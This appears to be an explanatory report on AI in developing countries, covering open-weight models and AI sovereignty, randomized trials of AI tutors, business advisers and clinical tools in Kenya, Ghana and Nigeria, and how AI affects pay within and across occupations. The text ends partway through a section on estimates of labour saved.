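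Small AI usually removes one obstacle by relying on something else. Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, works offline but needs a phone with a camera and enough memory. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers don't need a smartphone, internet access or the ability to read. But its large model runs in a data centre, so they still need a phone and a signal.

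Small models are also less capable, especially on complex or open-ended questions, and they fail more often in conditions their training data did not cover. Many such tools will never cover their costs, because the people who need them have little money. Governments or donors would have to fund them, as they do other services that poor people cannot afford.

### Should poorer countries build their own AI?

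The World Bank advises countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local needs, and only later advance the technology by building frontier models, the most capable of their time. The cost rises steeply along the way:

| Approach | Example | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Link an existing model to local documents | Buenos Aires's city chatbot | Information on more than 1,300 procedures, and help from Amazon's cloud business |
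| Train an open model further | Latam-GPT, built on Meta's Llama 3 | Nearly 200 professionals from 15 countries |
| Train a model from scratch | India's Sarvam AI | More than 4,000 Nvidia chips for six months, with government support |
| Compete at the frontier | The American company xAI's Colossus supercomputer | More than $7 billion of hardware by June 2025 |

Many governments want more control than this advice would give them. To gain what they call AI sovereignty, they are paying for local models and data centres or requiring companies to keep data in the country. They argue that depending on a foreign supplier is risky. The supplier can raise its prices, favour its own products, stop publishing its models or obey an order from its home government, and a country whose clinics and tax offices rely on it will find it hard to switch.

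The Bank accepts that these dangers exist but doubts that sovereignty removes them. A national data centre still runs on foreign chips, and the law of a cloud company's home country may apply to data stored abroad. AI is also cheaper at scale, so costs rise when every country builds its own. This hurts small countries most, because they have the fewest users to share the bill and the most urgent other uses for the money. Data centres have also met local opposition in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico.

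Much of the dispute depends on whether good open-weight models will remain available. The Bank warns that the "window" may be closing, because the open share of notable new models fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. But the share rose from 45 to 50 percent in 2023 and barely changed between 2024 and 2025. It is also an imperfect measure of the danger, because a country needs only a few good open models, and the number of closed ones makes little difference to it.

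Companies in three countries released open-weight models in late 2026. France's Mistral released Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). China's Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and by early December the model led other open-weight models on one independent index, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In the United States, Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at a tenth of the cost, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

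This favours the Bank's approach, since a country can switch between suppliers and keep using any weights it has downloaded. But running open weights still requires compute. At two gigabytes per billion parameters, Large 4 would need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory. A country without a suitable data centre would have to rent one abroad, which brings back some of the dependence.

Limits on access to models give the other side some support. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Those organizations could use it to secure their software, but a bank or ministry left off the list could not. The wait was fairly short, since in June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model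 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Even a short delay can matter in cyberdefence, where attackers may already have newer tools.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies and would apply to deploying restricted models overseas. They would exempt access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as well as technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would therefore have little effect on people who use a Chinese chatbot, but would matter more to a government that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data centre to try to become less dependent.

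On balance, the Bank is right that a low-income country should not try to build a frontier model. It could not come close to affording one, and would still depend on foreign chips. But relying on a single foreign service is risky, as advocates of sovereignty argue. It would be cheaper to guard against this by keeping a mid-sized open model on a domestic server for essential services, with staff who know how to run it. The Bank proposes a similar compromise of open models, several suppliers and data centres shared by neighbouring countries.

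### Which shortage stops whom

The evidence points to a different first obstacle for each group. The order is a judgement, since no single study compares all of them.

| Who | What is likely to stop them first |
|---|---|
| Rural household in a low-income country | Electricity, a phone or the price of data |
| Poor person who is already online | Digital skills, then language |
| Small firm in a middle-income country | Not knowing which tools are useful, then cost |
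| Local developer adapting a model | Local-language data, skilled staff and affordable compute |
| Government seeking a frontier model | Chips, money and specialist researchers |

In the World Bank's survey, governments in poorer countries named a lack of skills, poor connectivity and weak support for local languages as the main obstacles to using AI with the public. For internal work, the main obstacle was the quality and availability of data. A ministry with good computers may still keep its records on paper or scattered across offices.

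Fixing one problem often exposes another. Clinics in Thailand that were short of specialists received a Google tool that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because of poor lighting, and uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute over the clinics' internet connections.

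## What have trials in developing countries found?

Trials in developing countries have found that AI can raise pupils' test scores and help health workers write better treatment plans. They have not yet shown that AI advice in clinics makes patients healthier. The main trial to measure income tested an AI business adviser in Kenya and found no clear average gain. The adviser harmed weaker businesses and may have helped stronger ones.

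The best of these trials use a lottery to decide who gets the tool. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the tool. Surveys of which firms use AI can't show cause in this way.

### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food restaurants. About half got free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions. Its instructions described how small Kenyan businesses work, so it might suggest that an owner who needed money start a chama, an informal savings group, instead of seeking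 venture capital.

The researchers asked about revenue and profit four times over the next two months. They combined the answers into one index and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary between businesses. On average, the adviser made no clear difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range (the 95 percent confidence interval) from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

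That average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses, a split the researchers had planned in advance to look for. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the paper, reports that businesses below the median before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser. Those above the median may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for harm is firmer, because in the working paper the estimated range for weaker businesses was entirely below zero, while the range for stronger ones included a small loss.

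Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. A program the researchers trained to predict an owner's group from her messages did no better than chance. The groups differed in which of the two dozen or so suggestions each owner carried out. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones. Without the adviser, 39 percent of them mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often found changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power for blackouts, a new detergent for a car wash or gaming accessories to rent out in an internet café.

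A discount could harm a business by reducing its profit on each sale. Suppose a trader buys milk for $80 and sells it for $100, keeping $20. If she cuts her price by 10 percent and sells the same amount, she keeps only $10. To get back to $20, she would have to sell twice as much milk, which is unlikely if the stall next door cuts its price too. Her customers gain what she loses, so some of what weaker businesses lost may have gone to their customers, though the trial did not measure this.

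*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split to the owners' judgment. This is plausible but less certain than the split itself, because the lottery decided who got the adviser, but owners chose which suggestions to follow. Weaker owners may have known which ideas were better but lacked the cash to try them. The owners were also not typical Kenyan traders. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements, and the median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The results also rely on self-reported revenue and profit.

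In trials among office workers in rich countries, AI has mostly helped weaker workers more. Those trials used narrow writing or support tasks, in which most of the AI's suggestions were usable. People running a business have far more opportunity to choose a bad suggestion.

### Tutoring in Ghana and Nigeria

Rori is a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp that sets short exercises at the pupil's level and gives a hint, then a worked solution, when the pupil gets stuck. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested it in 11 schools in Ghana that belong to Rising Academies, the network that created Rori. Pupils in five randomly chosen schools used it on a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Pupils in the other six schools had their usual lessons without it.

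Both groups took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Pupils without Rori improved by about two correct answers, and pupils with it by about five. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which is large for an education programme. Henkel and colleagues estimate that adding a pupil costs about $5 once the school has phones.

That figure is less certain than it looks, for several reasons. The lottery included only 11 schools, so one unusually good head teacher could have shifted the result. The main statistical test nevertheless treated the 477 pupils as if each had entered the lottery separately. About 30 percent of the pupils in the Rori schools missed the second test, compared with 20 percent in the others. The Rori pupils also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, and spending that hour on worksheets might have given them part of the same benefit.

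*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial in Nigeria that used an ordinary chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, as an English tutor. The researchers held a lottery among 1,328 pupils, typically aged 15, who had volunteered at nine state schools in Benin City. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks in mid-2024. They worked in pairs at a computer, using prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not just give answers, while a teacher walked around and kept them on task.

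The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the other pupils had little reason to learn. The gain was 0.24 for English alone and 0.21 on the school's end-of-year English exam. The exam is the most persuasive evidence because the school set it independently and it covered the whole year's work.

The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, though De Simone and colleagues estimate that adding one more would cost $9. Dropout was again a problem, as 36 percent of the lottery's winners and half of its losers did not take the final test. The effect remained positive when the researchers recalculated it under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils. Without the largest school, however, the overall gain falls by half, to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every result in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*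 using its data and code. This rules out errors in running the calculations but can't make up for the missing pupils' scores.

Students who were not selected for the programme got no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of 18 hours of English lessons, a supervising teacher and the chatbot. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra teaching time explains little of the gain, because tutoring in large groups usually has small effects. A third group with a teacher but no chatbot would have shown how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

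These two programmes seem to have been unusually successful. The World Bank combined 17 estimates from six studies of AI tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from 30 sessions. The Bank warns that this average may still be too high, because small pilots with good results are more likely to be published.

### What "a year of learning" means

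Reports of these trials often convert the gains into years of schooling. To do this, researchers estimate how much pupils' scores rise in an ordinary school year and divide the programme's effect by that amount:

years of schooling = effect of the programme ÷ gain in an ordinary school year

The World Bank equates one standard deviation with at least 4.7 years of schooling in low- and middle-income countries, or about 0.21 standard deviations a year. De Simone and colleagues use a lower figure for Nigeria, which works out to about 0.16. Henkel and colleagues estimated a year's learning mainly from how much the pupils without Rori improved. The table shows the results when one rate replaces all three.

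| Result | Effect, standard deviations | Years, as the researchers give them | Years, at 4.7 per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana, mathematics | 0.36 | About 1 | 1.7 |
| Copilot, Nigeria, whole test | 0.31 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Copilot, Nigeria, English | 0.24 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Average of six studies | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The trial in Ghana found the largest effect, but in the researchers' own figures that effect equals fewer years of learning than the one in Nigeria. The less pupils normally learn in a year, the more years any gain is worth. Two years of learning in six weeks therefore mostly shows how little many pupils learn in an ordinary year. It does not mean that they covered two years of the syllabus. De Simone and colleagues also convert the English gain into years of schooling in a high-performing country. On that scale, it is 0.3 of a year if the effect lasts one year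 and 0.9 if it lasts for the rest of secondary school.

Their forecast for a longer programme is much less believable. They predict that a full school year with perfect attendance would raise scores by 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that each extra session adds as much as the one before. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average pupil above almost 99 percent of her classmates.

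### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested the same kind of AI tool twice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. While an officer types up a visit, the tool, AI Consult, checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing, but decides alone what to do about it.

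The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool. The second, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used a lottery among 103 officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers checked whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

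In a third study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. The workers then received AI comments and could revise the plan. A doctor separately examined each patient, provided the actual treatment and later compared the worker's plans from before and after the AI comments. From the second month, after the researchers fixed an error, the doctors saw the two plans in random order without knowing which was which.

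| Study | What readers of the notes found | What happened to patients, or what doctors who examined them found |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% without AI; chance could explain the gap |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.7 times as high | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0% without AI; no significant difference |
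| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Academic doctors preferred the plans revised with AI | Doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement |

After adjusting for the uneven spread of the two groups' patients across the 16 clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. The raw failure rates in the second row make the tool look slightly harmful because they don't account for this unevenness. In one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and only 24 saw one without.

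The model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so even a small benefit could be worth having. If it did prevent five failures, each would have cost $8 to prevent, not counting the computers, record system and staff that the clinics already had. Officers with the tool also prescribed about 15 cents less in antibiotics per patient, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

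Rare but serious cases are hard to detect in a trial of this size. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred an infant with a heart defect to a specialist. She says she would have missed the defect without AI Consult. One such case barely changes an average across thousands of people with coughs and fevers. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial able to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital stays would need more than 100,000 patients.

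The Kano study raises the possibility that a plan can be better written without being a better plan. A doctor who reads the notes afterwards can tell whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom. The AI can't detect this either, because it has only what the worker wrote down. This casts some doubt on the improvements at Penda, which reviewers also judged from records.

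The doctors in Kano could also have been wrong, so Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests as a further check. With AI help, the workers' plans included fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The plans did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. Unnecessary tests use up money that a poor clinic could have spent on medicine.

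For ethical reasons, the patients in Kano did not receive the AI-assisted care, so the study can't show whether it would have changed their health. Many were also harder cases than these workers normally treat. The workers said they would have referred 77 percent of the patients to a doctor.

### Screening, reminders and text messages

AI has a clearer record in health when it does one narrow job that no one is available to do. Low-income countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists in total, about one for every million people, and software that reads scans can fill part of that gap. According to the World Bank, eye screening with AI in Bangladeshi clinics raised the number of patients screened daily by 39.5 percent. In Rwanda, patients whose eye images were graded by AI were 30 percent more likely to follow up on a referral than those who had to wait for a person to grade theirs. A trial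 in Malawi found that computer-aided chest X-rays helped people with tuberculosis start treatment.

Whether the software is worth its price depends on what it replaces. A government assessment in Maharashtra, India, found that the software was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at reading X-rays for tuberculosis. At mobile lung camps in Nigeria, the organisers had to pay for portable X-ray machines and software licences. Screening with the software there cost much more than asking about symptoms and found only eight more cases.

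In Kenya, AI has also helped target subsidies for malaria drugs. When the drugs are cheap, some people without malaria take them, which wastes money. Drug shops used software that checks a photo of a malaria test, so the subsidy could go to people who had tested positive. More customers took a test, and the cost of treating each person with malaria fell.

PROMPTS, a Kenyan service for pregnant women and new mothers, works by text message and so needs only a basic phone. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, it sends advice and appointment reminders, and its helpdesk sorts the women's questions by urgency. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, tested it with 6,139 women in a trial that randomized 40 health facilities. They looked at what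 the women knew, how well they had prepared for the birth and what care they received. These outcomes could all lead to better health but don't measure it directly.

Another study, *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, found that women in poor urban settlements who enrolled used the service heavily. Their knowledge and use of care changed in some areas, and the researchers called for more work to make such changes consistent. Neither study isolates the effect of AI, because the women also received reminders and advice that a much simpler system could send.

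### Monsoon forecasts in India

Farmers in much of India have to decide what and how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A farmer who expects late rain can buy less seed or choose a crop that needs less water. The World Bank reports that giving farmers in the state of Telangana access to monsoon forecasts brought benefits more than half as large as those from big irrigation schemes.

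The Bank offers this as an example of what AI can do for the public. The trial shows only that a good forecast is valuable, and an equally accurate one from a conventional weather model would help the farmer just as much. AI matters here if it provides good forecasts where there were none. It plausibly can, since an AI weather model is expensive to train but may need only a laptop to run. Google's AI flood forecasts, for example, do not need long records from river gauges, and 80 countries can use them free of charge.

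Using a forecast also takes less judgment than using a business adviser. The farmer still has to decide what to plant, but she doesn't have to sort one good idea from twenty poor ones. However, the forecast will sometimes be wrong, and a farmer who planted more because of it could lose more than if she had ignored it.

### Why the same tool helps some people and harms others

Users of AI can make mistakes by following bad advice or ignoring good advice. The health workers in Kano did both. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. At Penda, ignoring good advice was the larger problem. An expert panel rated 92 percent of a sample of red warnings as safe and appropriate, yet officers fully followed only 20 percent of them. The panel thought 72 percent of the officers'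 responses had no good clinical justification.

These results suggest that a common safeguard, leaving the final decision to a person, offers limited protection when that person lacks the training to judge the AI's advice. AI is often introduced because people lack that training.

Users who start out ahead may also learn more from AI. In the Nigerian tutoring programme, pupils with better grades and those from better-off homes gained most. For many of the poorer pupils, the programme was one of their first experiences with a computer. All pupils seem to have benefited somewhat, so the problem is milder than in Kenya, but unequal gains would still widen the gap between pupils in a class.

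Good design can reduce the harm to pupils' learning. In a Turkish trial that the World Bank describes, pupils practised mathematics with either an ordinary chatbot or a version that gave hints and withheld the answers. Both groups did better while they had the AI. After the researchers removed it, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one. The version with hints reduced this loss. In Brazil, AI supported teachers by grading pupils' essays. The teachers spent more time discussing writing with the pupils, who did better in a college entrance exam.

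### From pilots to national services

The World Bank says that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The figure comes from a review of 9,762 studies, of which 17 qualified. To qualify, a study also had to concern frontline care, involve real patients and health workers, and take place where resources were scarce. A study that measured the health of surgical patients in a rich country's hospital would not have counted. The percentage therefore exaggerates how rarely researchers measure such effects. Of the 57 studies that met the other conditions, 17, or 30 percent, measured them. But a health minister in a poor country still has only those 17 studies to go on, and they are spread over many diseases and tools.

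Most of the trials also tested models that are now old. The Kenyan business adviser and the Nigerian tutor used GPT-4, from 2023, and AI Consult used GPT-4o. Newer models are far more capable and would probably give fewer bad suggestions, which would help most where users follow advice they can't judge. They would help less where officers ignore good warnings, and no model can account for a symptom that nobody recorded. Researchers in Rwanda tried to capture such missing details by recording consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

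Pilots usually get more support than an ordinary school or clinic could expect. The Nigerian programme trained its teachers for three days, gave them lesson guides and sent monitors to the sessions. Penda had used electronic records since 2017. An early version of its tool ran only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60 percent of visits. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically, and the tool's effect grew after Penda worked to persuade staff to use it. Korom and colleagues say their results depended on this work.

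Penda's earlier experience also suggests that simpler software can achieve a lot. Before it used language models, Penda added fixed reminders for common conditions to its record system. Together with other efforts to improve care, these reminders raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. AI Consult therefore had less left to improve at Penda than it might have in a typical public clinic, though such a clinic would also find it harder to install.

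Researchers followed Penda's patients for only 14 days and the Kenyan businesses for only two months, and they did not follow the Nigerian pupils after the tutoring ended. Of the main studies, only the Kenyan business trial measured earnings. De Simone and colleagues estimate that their programme will return between $161 and $260 for every dollar spent, but this assumes that the gain in English will raise the pupils' wages by 14 percent for 40 years. They base the wage effect on data from Kenya. If the pupils forget most of what they learned, or can't find jobs that use English, the return will be much smaller.

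Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and India are all lower-middle-income countries, so the evidence is thinnest for the poorest countries, where fewer people have the phones and electricity that these tools need. Even where conditions are better, many pilots never become national services, as AI4D's *Getting to scale* points out. One exception is PROMPTS, which AI4D says has reached three million Kenyan mothers and raised attendance at prenatal check-ups by 20 percent. AI4D supports AI projects in developing countries, so these are a supporter's figures.

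A larger programme can also face problems that a pilot does not. The World Bank warns that AI companies now sell their services below cost to win customers, so prices may rise once a health ministry depends on them. If screening finds ten times as many people with damaged eyes or lungs, they will need ten times as many appointments with specialists, who are already in short supply.

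## Within a country, do low-paid or well-paid workers gain more?

Well-paid workers have probably saved the most time with AI so far, because people mostly use it for the kind of work done in well-paid occupations. But when people in one occupation use AI for the same task, the least skilled have often improved most. Neither pattern has clearly changed anyone's pay. In rich countries, AI has had little measurable effect on wages, and studies disagree about whether it has led employers to hire fewer young people.

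### Within one occupation, novices often improve most

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with those who didn't yet. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. In an earlier draft, the gain was 35 percent for the least skilled agents and about zero for the best, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*.

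Noy and Zhang (2023) found a similar pattern in writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time people needed by 40 percent and helped the weaker writers most, as Fan and Nguyen (2026) report in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*.

Both studies first appeared in 2023 and tested models that are now long out of date, but a newer experiment had a similar result. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared people with more and less education. The better-educated group did better by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it, a reduction of about three-quarters. Education still made a difference in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the tool had mostly compensated for weaker skills rather than improved them. The support agents, by contrast, seemed to learn from their assistant, and their English improved,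 especially among agents outside the United States.

The evidence from programming is more mixed. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a research review, describes trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. In a separate trial, 16 experienced developers worked on software projects they knew well. They expected AI to make them 20 to 24 percent faster, but it made them 19 percent slower. That trial was small and used tools from early 2025.

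Experts may benefit more from agents than beginners do. A chatbot helps a beginner with one step at a time, while an agent gives her a finished program and she has to judge whether it works. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) interprets Anthropic's data as a sign that experienced engineers benefit increasingly from agents, while newcomers have agents do the work and perform worse. The Kenyan business owners also needed good judgment to benefit from AI.

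However, experience in a field does not guarantee a gain from agents. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at an industrial company tried an agent on two separate days. They did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce software that worked better than they did without it. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason, and on the second day the quality of their code came closer to that of work done without AI. Work with the agent matched or beat unaided work on both days in only one task, which involved a lot of repetitive typing.

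*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why results could change as AI improves. In many of the cases it models, inequality between workers first falls and then rises. To see one way this could happen, suppose a lawyer's output is her writing skill multiplied by her skill with clients, and AI can do only the writing. In this invented example, the novice scores 4 for writing and 5 for clients, and the expert scores 8 and 10.

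| AI's writing skill | Novice's output | Expert's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 16 | 80 | 160 | 80 |

An AI that writes as well as the expert helps only the novice. An AI that writes better than the expert helps both, but the expert gains more because she is better with clients. With either AI, the novice produces half as much as the expert, up from a quarter without AI. The better AI therefore increases inequality if it is measured by the gap in output, but reduces it if it is measured by the ratio.

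### Why higher output need not raise pay

A support agent who resolves 15 percent more issues an hour does not automatically earn 15 percent more. Suppose a company has 100 agents and the number of customer calls stays the same. With AI, 87 agents can handle the calls. The company could pay each of them 15 percent more for about the same total wages, but it has little reason to unless they could earn more elsewhere. A rival that can buy the same software will not pay much extra for an agent whose improvement comes from it.

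Novices could still gain by getting or keeping jobs that would otherwise have been too difficult for them. Experienced workers may lose, since employers have less reason to pay for experience if beginners can do nearly as well.

Danish data suggest that people can benefit from AI at work without a visible change in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers said the chatbots made them more productive. Yet after two years, the study ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same even for workers who reported large benefits.

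### How losing tasks can raise or lower a job's pay

Pay also depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that each worker has to do all of a job's remaining tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. If software takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. Computers did both in American offices between 1980 and 2018:

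| Occupation | Tasks computers mostly took over | Workers, millions | Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 → 1.11 | $13.07 → $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | Harder ones, such as checking prices against government support levels | 0.54 → 1.48 | $14.30 → $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea more widely by comparing old and new task descriptions for 303 occupations. They judged how much expertise a task needed by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. In occupations that lost easier tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall compared with other occupations. The opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost harder tasks.

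Lower pay in an occupation can therefore help poorer workers who move into it. An inventory clerk whose pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 lost $1.87 an hour, but a newcomer who would otherwise have earned $10 gained $2.43. Satellite navigation has similarly let many more people drive taxis. The job once required detailed knowledge of local streets, which set taxi drivers apart from other drivers, Thompson told MIT Sloan.

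Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. The average pay of accounting clerks may have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that companies may have needed fewer clerks once each could do more. And these results concern computers, so they can't show which tasks AI will take over. If AI handles the hard questions, it could open jobs to more people and lower the pay for those jobs. It could instead raise the remaining workers' pay but leave fewer openings for beginners if it does the routine drafting.

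### Across occupations, AI use favours the well paid

Most experiments can't show which occupations benefit, because all the participants do the same task. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, gives the example of a law firm where a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner manages clients. If both used AI to draft the same memo, the associate might improve more. In their usual work, though, AI could take over much of the associate's job but little of the partner's.

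To compare occupations, Fan and Nguyen used five samples of about a million Claude chats each, from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic's software had matched each chat to a task on an official American list of occupations. Fan and Nguyen estimated how many hours AI saved in each of nine broad occupational groups and ranked the groups by each country's own wages. They then calculated an AI concentration index for each country:

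index = (2 ÷ μ) × the sum, over all occupations, of g × (R − ½) × e

In this formula, g is an occupation's share of the hours that AI saves in the country, and e is its share of workers. R is the midpoint of the occupation's place in the wage ranking, which runs from 0 for the lowest paid to 1 for the highest, and μ is the sum of g × e over all occupations. Because the formula subtracts ½ from R, hours saved in the lower half of the ranking reduce the index, and hours saved in the upper half raise it.

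Consider an invented country with three occupations, each employing a third of workers:

| Occupation, from lowest to highest paid | e | R | g | g × (R − ½) × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.05 | −0.0056 |
| Shop staff | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Office professionals | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0.80 | 0.0889 |

The last column adds up to 0.0833. Since μ is 1/3, 2 ÷ μ is 6, and the index is 6 × 0.0833 = 0.5. The index would be zero if each occupation had a third of the savings, and 0.67 if the professionals had all of them.

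The United States scored 0.49 in February 2026, close to the invented country's score. Professionals made up 23 percent of American workers but got 84 percent of the time savings. Kenya scored 0.78, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Scores were generally lower in richer countries, which means AI use was spread more widely across their occupations.

The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It rose in only about 20 and did not change in about a third, because all the chats in those countries were in one occupational group. The 110 include countries for which Fan and Nguyen borrowed wage or employment data from a similar country. Among the 81 countries with their own data in all three periods, the index fell in 43.

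This is some evidence that AI is spreading to lower-paid work, but Claude's own customers may also have changed. Unusually many of Claude's early users were software engineers, so the index could fall as other people sign up, even if the overall mix of AI users stays the same. Fan and Nguyen also found that the index fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because AI models have learned more from those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents. The difference was only about 0.004 over three months, compared with a gap of 0.49 between Tanzania and the United States.

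### What a score near 1 means

If all of a country's AI use falls in its best-paid occupation, the index equals one minus that occupation's share of workers. In the invented country, that is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the best-paid occupation employed only 2 percent of workers, the index would be 0.98, the same as Tanzania's. A very high score therefore partly reflects how few people have professional jobs.

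Privacy rules probably push the scores of poorer countries up further. Anthropic leaves a task out of a country's data if too few chats there involve it. As a result, about 29 percent of chats have no task in the country data, compared with 3 percent in the worldwide data. In a country with few users, this rule would remove a handful of chats about nursing or shop work but keep the more numerous chats about software.

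The index also classifies tasks without recording who does them. It probably counts a student's request for homework help as a teacher saving two and a half hours, because its task list includes "assist students with coursework". Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than elsewhere, so some of the apparent gains for well-paid professionals there may be gains for students, who earn little or nothing.

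Other choices matter less or work in the opposite direction. Fan and Nguyen say the index is zero when AI use matches employment, but under their printed formula this is true only when all the groups are the same size. The standard version, which leaves out the extra weighting by e, would give the United States 0.44 instead of 0.49. The data also exclude use by companies that connect their own software directly to Claude. About half of that use is for computing and mathematics, so including it would raise the index.

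AI use probably does lean towards better-paid work, but the index is a much less reliable guide to how much Tanzania differs from Kenya, or to whether ordinary workers in either country use AI at all.

### Is AI saving $2.7 trillion of labour a year?

Fan and Nguyen also put a price on the time that AI saves, which they call its labour cost equivalent. For each task in each country:

labour cost equivalent = number of chats × hours saved per chat × hourly wage

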